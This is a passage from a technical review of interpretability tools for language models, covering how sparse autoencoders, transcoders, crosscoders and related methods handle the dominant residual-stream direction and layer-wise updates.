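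Delisle and Tan call these tilted entries tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1 percent of the working entries, and at most 2.6 percent recurred in another run. A tile seems important because removing it breaks the cancellation. In the example, removing one of the two entries loses 50 along PC1 and leaves a sideways error of 87. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top 50 entries, one at a time, they reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage in four models. A high importance score can therefore reflect how much error an entry was cancelling rather than how much the model relies on a feature.

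Some dictionaries also contain an entry that points almost exactly along PC1, and these entries recurred in every run. Gemma-2-2B had two. This fits the finding in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that a pair of entries pointing in opposite directions reconstructs most of PC1, whatever the dictionary size or sparsity. Those entries had no clear interpretation, so an entry can recur without representing a recognizable concept.

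Penalizing strength makes the choice less arbitrary, because the single entry in the example needs a total strength of 100 and the tilted pair needs 200. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAE, the share of the top 50 entries that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while reconstruction error and sparsity changed by less than 1 percent. SAEs with the older penalty on the sum of strengths didn't have the problem in any model tested. But tilted entries still made up 73 percent of GPT-2's top 50 with the added penalty. Most recurred, but they were still partly rebuilding PC1.

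### Taking the dominant direction out

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract each state's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before returning the reconstruction to the language model. The table compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained this way.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Unexplained outside PC1, ordinary | Unexplained outside PC1, remedy | Top 50 that recur, ordinary | Top 50 that recur, remedy |
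|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The remedy made the most important entries much more reproducible, but it substantially improved reconstruction only in Qwen-2.5-7B. In that model, the ordinary SAE used about 27 of its 64 active entries on directions partly aligned with PC1 even at ordinary tokens, compared with one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. When reconstructions replaced the model's original states, the remedy reduced the damage to predictions by 44 percent in Qwen and by 0.6 to 11 percent in the other models.

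For an existing dictionary, one can exclude from the ranking any entry whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removed at most 4 percent of the working entries, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 recurred.

The filtered rankings were also more useful for editing a model. Delisle and Tan chose five entries from each top 50 and changed their strengths to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". Edits using the original top 50 never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Edits using the filtered top 50 succeeded in 9, 32 and 4 percent of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the original ranking was already reliable, the success rate stayed at about 65 percent.

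Other tests showed less benefit. The average accuracy of probes that used 20 entries changed by less than 1 point in every model. The top entries were easier for language models to describe in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but harder in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The remedy mainly changes which entries rank highest and has less effect on how much the dictionary as a whole reveals about the text.

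The language model still depends on PC1, so the remedy adds it back. Replacing every token's PC1 component with the overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. When Delisle and Tan instead used the average for the same position in the text, Llama's loss stayed at 2.60. Llama's predictions therefore depend on a large PC1 value at the right position, but hardly on how that value varies from text to text. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, perhaps because its massive activations are less tied to one position. Leaving out the first token lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama, but left it above 99 percent in Qwen.

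### What a strength can measure

Correcting for length and removing the dominant direction (PC1) solve different problems. Delisle and Tan tried scaling each state to length 1 before training, which stops tokens with long state vectors from getting higher scores. The unexplained fraction outside PC1 rose only from 13.65 to 13.80 percent in GPT-2 and from 22.14 to 22.15 percent in Pythia-1.4B. If PC1 is removed instead, inner-product scores still grow with the length of the remaining vector.

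Both problems were probably present in Naihin and Stambler's main experiment. At the same layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 99.1 percent of the variance, but only 2.5 percent after they removed the 0.8 percent of tokens with the longest activation vectors. Some of the advantage of scoring by angle may therefore come from reducing the influence of those tokens. Training a standard SAE without them and repeating the probes would show how much of the advantage they explain.

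If length is the only problem, one can still compare two entries at the same token, because the length multiplies both scores equally, apart from a small shift from the thresholds. To compare one entry across tokens, one first has to divide its score by each state's norm. The angle-based SAE already removes most of the effect of length. With a = 0.26, the first French token would score 1.75 times as high as the second, which is the right order but less than the true ratio of 2.5.

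Dividing a tile's strength by the norm doesn't help, because the strength is one share of a total that another training run would divide differently. Even a precise value therefore doesn't measure a property of the text. Before treating an entry's strength as a quantity, one should check the entry's alignment with PC1 and, if possible, whether it recurs in a second run.

A large average state can distort strengths too. If μ is the average, the score is

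w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

and the first term is the same for every token. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that when this term is large, some entries are active on every input and others on none, whatever the input contains. Subtracting the average before training cut the share of entries that were inactive at the start from 98 percent to under 5 percent in AlphaFold3, a protein model. The language models they tested could all be trained without inactive entries, so the problem is less serious there. But a constant offset can still make an entry look strong when its strength barely depends on the text.

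Even a pure cosine with the raw state leaves out the RMSNorm gains. Naihin and Stambler propose applying the gains to the state before computing the cosine, but have not tested this.

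## Tools that read what each layer writes

An SAE trained on the accumulated state detects a feature at every layer where it is present, even at layers that contributed nothing to it. To find out what a layer contributes, researchers train dictionaries on updates, or on the relation between a block's input and its update. These tools avoid finding the same feature at every layer, but they leave out much of what the next block reads.

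### MLP updates as lists of words

An MLP block already contains a kind of dictionary. Each neuron has an input vector kᵢ, which determines how active the neuron is, and an output vector vᵢ, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activity. Leaving out the biases, the update is

u = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the block's input and f is its nonlinear function. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) multiplied the output vectors by the unembedding. This scores every vocabulary token, giving each neuron a ranked list of words. The list is the same for every text, and only the strength mᵢ changes.

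To check whether the lists mean anything, graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring words for each of ten output vectors per layer, in GPT-2 and in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The top words for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". In GPT-2, 37 percent of the words fitted a recognizable concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. In the other model, the figures were 55 and 23 percent. Whole updates were harder to interpret, probably because each one mixes thousands of output vectors. Excluding punctuation and function words, only 12 percent of their top words fitted a concept in GPT-2 and 20 percent in the other model.

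Geva and colleagues also studied how words become and stop being the top prediction in a larger GPT-2. When an MLP block made a word the top prediction for good, the block's ten largest contributions gave that word an average score of 1.3. When the top word dropped sharply, they gave it an average score of 0.1. Words therefore lost the lead mainly because other words rose, not because the block pushed them down.

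The derivation leaves out normalization, although Geva and colleagues report that their findings also hold with it. The norm of the residual stream changes the size of the effect but not the order of the words in a list.

More recent measurements suggest that updates point towards the model's final answer only near the end of the network. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 Small, converted each block's update into logits, and measured the angle between those logits and the model's final logits. The angle for MLP updates was about 85 degrees through most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers. The angle for attention updates was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer.

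The angles don't establish Oskin's conclusion that most of the network computes in directions that the unembedding discards. An update that promotes "coffee" and "tea" is nearly at right angles to the final logits of a sentence about Paris, but still changes them. The unembedding also has few directions to discard, since Stolfo and colleagues found only about a dozen in GPT-2 Small that barely affect the logits. Early updates can therefore promote recognizable words, as Geva and colleagues found, without promoting the word the model finally predicts.

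Oskin's evidence on attention is stronger. Rotating the attention heads' value vectors by 10 degrees towards the output directions raised the loss 64 times as much as rotating them by the same amount at random. The difference almost vanished when each token kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing it with those of other tokens. Attention thus seems to depend on moving content that isn't yet a prediction, and a list of words describes such content poorly.

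### Dictionaries trained on updates

An attention block has no neurons to list, and many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things. Most current methods therefore learn a dictionary of features. They differ in which activations they take as input and which they reconstruct.

| Tool | Reads | Rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a block's output | the update | the same update |
| Transcoder | the block's input | the block's update |
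| Crosscoder | the states at several layers | the same states |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the input to one MLP block | its share of the updates of that block and all later MLP blocks |

A transcoder computes a few strengths from the block's input, as an SAE would, but uses them to predict the block's output. In a pre-norm model, a transcoder that takes the block's normalized input gives the same strengths for two states with the same direction. Its output, like the block's, is at the raw scale of the residual stream. The strengths therefore indicate how strongly the block responded, but not how much the response matters later, which also depends on the length of the state the response is added to.

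Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the same MLP outputs. In one test on Pythia-160M, with 32 active entries per token, a language model had to recognize the texts where an entry was active, using only a description of that entry. Its accuracy was 79 percent for the transcoder and 70 percent for the SAE. But replacing the MLP's output with the reconstruction raised Pythia-160M's loss by 1.23 percent with the transcoder and 1.10 percent with the SAE.

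They fixed this by adding a skip connection, a single matrix that maps the input directly to the output:

û = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps only the largest strengths. With the skip connection, recognition rose to 81 percent and the increase in loss fell to 0.73 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, this version scored 80 percent and increased loss by 0.53 percent, while the SAE scored 76 percent and increased loss by 1.60 percent. The skip connection's matrix handles the linear part of the block's work, so the dictionary only has to capture the rest. However, if the block strengthens "French" by scaling up what is already there, the matrix can do that alone, and no dictionary entry will show it.

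In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compared a transcoder with an SAE on a model whose true components they knew. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP block had 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active could write on any token, so each block's update was exactly a sum of eight known output vectors. They gave the transcoder and the SAE 8,192 dictionary entries each, with eight active, and matched each true vector to the closest direction in each dictionary. The average cosine was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's.

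This test favours the transcoder because the MLP block has the same form, so copying the block's weights would have been a perfect solution. An ordinary MLP block has far more neurons active at once, so no such copy exists. Even with this advantage, the cosine was 0.709, an angle of 45 degrees from the true vector.

Neither study tested transcoders against SAEs trained on the accumulated state. Paulo and colleagues still argue for transcoders, because earlier work found that SAEs on neighbouring states learn very similar features while SAEs on neighbouring MLP outputs learn separate ones. They acknowledge that they couldn't run benchmarks that involve removing a concept from a model, because these require a dictionary that contains all the information at a given point in the stream, and a transcoder covers only what one block does.

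### One feature across many layers

A crosscoder gives a feature a single dictionary entry for the whole network. If hₗ is the state after layer l, the strength of one entry is

f = ReLU(w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + w_L · h_L + c)

where each layer has its own detecting vector wₗ, and c sets the threshold. The entry then adds f · dₗ to the reconstruction at each layer, with a separate direction dₗ for each.

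At layer l, the entry contributes f times the length of dₗ, so the strength f is not a level at any particular layer. The ratio between the entry's contributions at two layers is the same for every text, so a single entry can't represent a feature that layer 21 erases in some texts but not in others.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary report from Anthropic, introduced crosscoders. In one example, two features combine to form a third, and all three persist. Separate SAEs would need 13 entries to describe this over several layers, whereas an ideal crosscoder would need three. On a real 18-layer model, the crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of entries. At large computing budgets, however, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

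Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually before and after it. Their directions also changed from layer to layer, more than one would expect if the residual stream only carried them forward.

A variant that covers a single MLP block helps to explain this. It reads only the state before the block but rebuilds both that state and the block's update. Its entries fell into three clear groups: features only in the earlier state, features only in the update, and features in both. Those in both often had a different direction in each. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks pass on many features and change only the direction they are written along. If so, a tool trained on updates will pick up old information written along new directions as well as new features.

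Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that standard crosscoders often fail to combine layers. They trained crosscoders on eight layers each and hid one layer at a time to see which entries changed. An entry's directions dₗ were typically spread over more than seven layers, but its strength depended on only about two.

They tried two repairs. One builds the vectors for all layers from a small set of shared patterns. The other, masking, hides randomly chosen layers during training but still requires the crosscoder to rebuild them. The table shows how well single entries predicted labels on six classification tasks, measured by F1 score, where 100 is perfect.

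| Model | SAEs on single layers | Standard crosscoder | Shared patterns | Shared patterns and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

In three of the four models, the standard crosscoder did much worse than ordinary SAEs on the accumulated state. The repaired versions did better than both, but apparently not because their entries drew on more layers. In Pythia-410M, the version without masking still depended on about two layers, and masking doubled that number but lowered the score by 6 points. In Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs still had the lowest reconstruction error. These results come from one training run per version.

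An entry that depends on only two layers may still detect a feature that exists in more, because neighbouring states are so similar that reading one of them can be enough. Demou and colleagues found, however, that entries that relied on one layer tended to detect digits or punctuation, while those that relied on many detected concepts such as US states or verbs of advocacy.

Cross-layer transcoders apply the same idea to updates. An entry reads the input to one MLP block and helps predict the outputs of that block and every later one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that this separates new features from those carried forward, because a later layer doesn't need its own entry for a feature that an earlier entry already accounts for. Many researchers still use a separate transcoder for each layer. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) analyses Qwen-3 models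 using transcoders with 163,840 entries per layer.

### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Another approach keeps the SAE on the accumulated state but first subtracts whatever one could have predicted from an earlier layer. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, selected a few layers of a model and fitted an affine map (a matrix A plus a constant vector c) from each selected layer to the next. They then trained an SAE on the remainder

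r = h′ − (Ah + c)

where h is the state at the earlier layer and h′ the state at the later one. To rebuild h′, they apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and add the reconstructed remainder.

The remainder equals the update between the two layers, h′ − h, only if A leaves every vector unchanged and c is zero. Suppose the layers in between usually multiply the raw level of "French" by 1.5, and the map has learned this.

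| Level at earlier layer | Level at later layer | Update | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | +3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 | 3 | +3 | +3 |

In the top row, the layers write +3 along the feature, but the remainder is zero because the write was predictable. In the middle row, they write nothing, and the remainder is −3 because they would usually have written +3. The remainder measures how unusual the later state is, given the earlier one. It also leaves out any feature that the layers routinely move to a new direction. The literal update would show such a move as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

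Poduval and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on four layers of Pythia-1.4B and on several sets of layers in Gemma-2-9B. Then, in a single run, they replaced the states at all the selected layers with the SAEs' reconstructions.

| Test | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia (higher is better) | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
| Increase in loss, Gemma (lower is better) | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |
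| Accuracy of the best single entry, Gemma (higher is better) | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Removing a misleading association, Pythia, 160 active entries (higher is better) | 0.035 | −0.022 |

ReSAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs but did roughly half as much damage to Gemma's predictions. They also made the effects of replacing several layers more predictable. With ordinary SAEs, the damage from replacing all the layers together was far from the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. ReSAEs with 80 or more active entries came much closer to that sum.

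Ordinary SAEs did better in some tests. When Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers of Pythia in one run, ordinary SAEs did less damage at the smallest numbers of active entries, but ReSAEs did less at 160 and 320. Ordinary SAEs were also usually better at removing a misleading association from a classifier, such as a link between gender and profession, without harming its other information. Turning off ReSAE entries at several layers at once seems to remove useful information too.

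Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs devote their capacity to what the next layers use. But ReSAEs can also draw on more active entries at later layers. An ordinary SAE with 160 active entries reconstructs each state from those 160. In a ReSAE, the affine maps carry earlier reconstructions forward, so the fourth layer's reconstruction draws on up to 640 entries from four dictionaries. Ordinary SAEs with more active entries at later layers would be a fairer comparison. The ReSAEs' lower variance explained may also matter less than it seems, since a few states with extremely large norms can dominate that measure.

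### Feeding an update back into the model

In *Write Back the Δ*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) used updates to change what a model computes, whereas the experiments above used them to describe a model. They ran a model once, took a vector from a deep layer, and added it to the stream at an earlier layer during a second run. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the vector went from layer 18 to layer 9. For this vector, they compared the full state at the later layer, the state at the earlier layer, and the change between the two, all scaled to the same length. The table shows how each affected perplexity on ordinary web text, where a decrease is an improvement.

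| Vector written back | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full later state | −3.49% | −3.81% | −3.52% | −3.66% |
| Earlier state | +1.10% | +0.87% | +1.11% | +0.14% |
| Change between them | −5.08% | −7.75% | −6.38% | −5.99% |

The change helped most in every model, while the earlier state made results slightly worse. This makes sense because the earlier layer already contains its own state, so a second copy adds nothing.

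The equal lengths complicate the comparison, however. The full later state is the sum of the earlier state and the change, so part of its fixed length goes to content that doesn't help. Suppose the change is at right angles to the earlier state and 0.7 times as long. Scaled to the same length, the full state contains only 57 percent as much of the change as the change alone does. If small effects add up, the full state would give an improvement of about 3.8 percent in Gemma 3 4B, which is what Ye and colleagues measured. The full state may therefore do worse only because it contains less of the same useful content.

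A further experiment partly answers this objection. Ye and colleagues trained a small network to choose which layers to connect and how strongly to write. It lowered Gemma 3 4B's perplexity from 23.8 to 22.1 when full states were fed back, and to 20.9 when only the changes were. The network could have compensated for a weak dose by writing more strongly, although training penalized strong writes. Stronger writes of the full state would also have added more of the unhelpful earlier state, which is a practical reason to feed back only the change.

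Some new architectures also let later layers use earlier layers' updates separately. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) confirms *Depth Memory*'s description of Attention Residuals as a method that selects among earlier updates. Luo and colleagues also found an advantage for updates over states in their smaller models. Selecting among states gave lower perplexity than ordinary addition at 220 million parameters (37.4 against 38.7), but higher perplexity at about 1 billion (31.8 against 29.7). Selecting among updates was better than addition at both sizes.

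### Why the accumulated state still matters

A block in an ordinary transformer reads the normalized sum of everything written so far. Suppose three layers each write 2 along the "French" direction, and a later neuron responds only when the raw level is above 5 (with the norm held constant). The total is 6, so the neuron responds. A tool trained on each update separately would find three writes, each too weak to activate the neuron alone, and might discard them all as noise.

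*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a feature that persists from one that several layers form together. A persistent feature stays in the sum until some block cancels it, so one update is enough to explain it, while a jointly formed feature is spread over several updates. Many crosscoder features strengthen gradually across layers, which is consistent with joint formation, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also create a feature and the next amplify it. Telling these apart requires tracing the computation.

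An informal experiment on GPT-2 XL tested how far back blocks rely on earlier writes. A researcher let each block read only the updates from a set number of the most recent layers. With the shortest limit, the loss was nearly 9. It fell smoothly towards the normal value of 3.14 as the limit grew, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. Blocks therefore seem to need more than the latest few updates, since otherwise the loss would have recovered at a much shorter limit.

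The gradual recovery is roughly what dilution would produce. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5 percent per layer, an update that later layers leave unchanged keeps 64 percent of its normalized level after 10 layers and 33 percent after 25. Old updates should therefore lose importance gradually.

The test is biased because a limit of 25 layers changes nothing in the first 25 of the model's 48 layers, so some of the recovery at longer limits comes from leaving more of the network unchanged. Testing limits of up to 20 layers, and applying them only from layer 20 onwards, would avoid this. Leaving out old updates also changes the length of the vector before normalization. If the vector becomes shorter, the recent updates have higher levels than usual after normalization, so part of the damage may come from the wrong scale rather than from missing information. Repeating the test with the original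 divisor held fixed would separate these two effects.

### Changes across layers and differences between inputs

Researchers use "difference" for two operations. The first is an update, which is the change in one token's state between two depths. The second is subtracting the state for one text from the state for another at the same depth. Suppose a French text and an English text have the following raw levels along a "French" direction.

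| | French text | English text | Difference between texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Layer 20 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Change across layers | +3 | +3 | 0 |

The layers in between add 3 to both texts, so the change across layers contains no information about which text is French. The difference between the texts contains that information, but not which layer produced the difference.

Subtracting one input's state from another's cancels whatever the two states share, including the average state and any large coordinate with the same value in both. If the first coordinate is always 100 and the second represents "French", the states (100, 3) and (100, 6) differ by (0, 3), which contains only the difference in "French".

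Subtracting the states of two texts can suggest a large contrast even when the next block receives the same input for both. The states (100, 3) and (200, 6) have the same direction, so RMSNorm gives the next block the same input, but their difference is (100, 3). Scaling both states to length 1 before subtracting would solve this, but a coordinate that the states share would then no longer cancel exactly. For (100, 3) and (100, 40), the first coordinates become 0.9996 and 0.928, because the larger second coordinate takes up more of the fixed length.

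In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) use differences between inputs as an alternative to SAEs. They pair data samples at random, subtract one sample's activation vector from the other's, and group similar differences with k-means clustering. The centre of each group becomes a concept direction. The only setting to choose is the number of concepts.

Tests of the method covered image, text and audio models, using the last transformer block and 6,144 concepts. They measured how well the best single concept could predict each labelled property. The method had the lowest error of all the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks. In Pythia-70M, its error for recognizing names of people, places and organizations was 0.112, compared with 0.132 for the best SAE. In BART, another text model, one type of SAE did better at recognizing the sentiment of film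 reviews, with an error of 0.555 compared with the method's 0.597.

The method is vulnerable to unequal norms because k-means compares raw distances, and a pair that includes one very long vector gives a very long difference. Cornet and colleagues noticed that some directions, where most samples are near zero but a few are extreme, tended to dominate the clustering and produce redundant concepts. They reduced this by giving such directions less weight. The weighting depends on how lopsided the values along a direction are, so it limits the influence of rare extremes but does not correct for ordinary differences in length between two samples.

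Cornet and colleagues' theoretical argument also assumes that the samples around each concept spread equally in all directions. This poorly describes residual streams in which one direction holds most of the variance. They derived a version without the assumption, but it did not improve their results, so the assumption may matter little in the models they tested. Most of these were encoders for images, text or audio, and the only GPT-type language model was the smallest Pythia.
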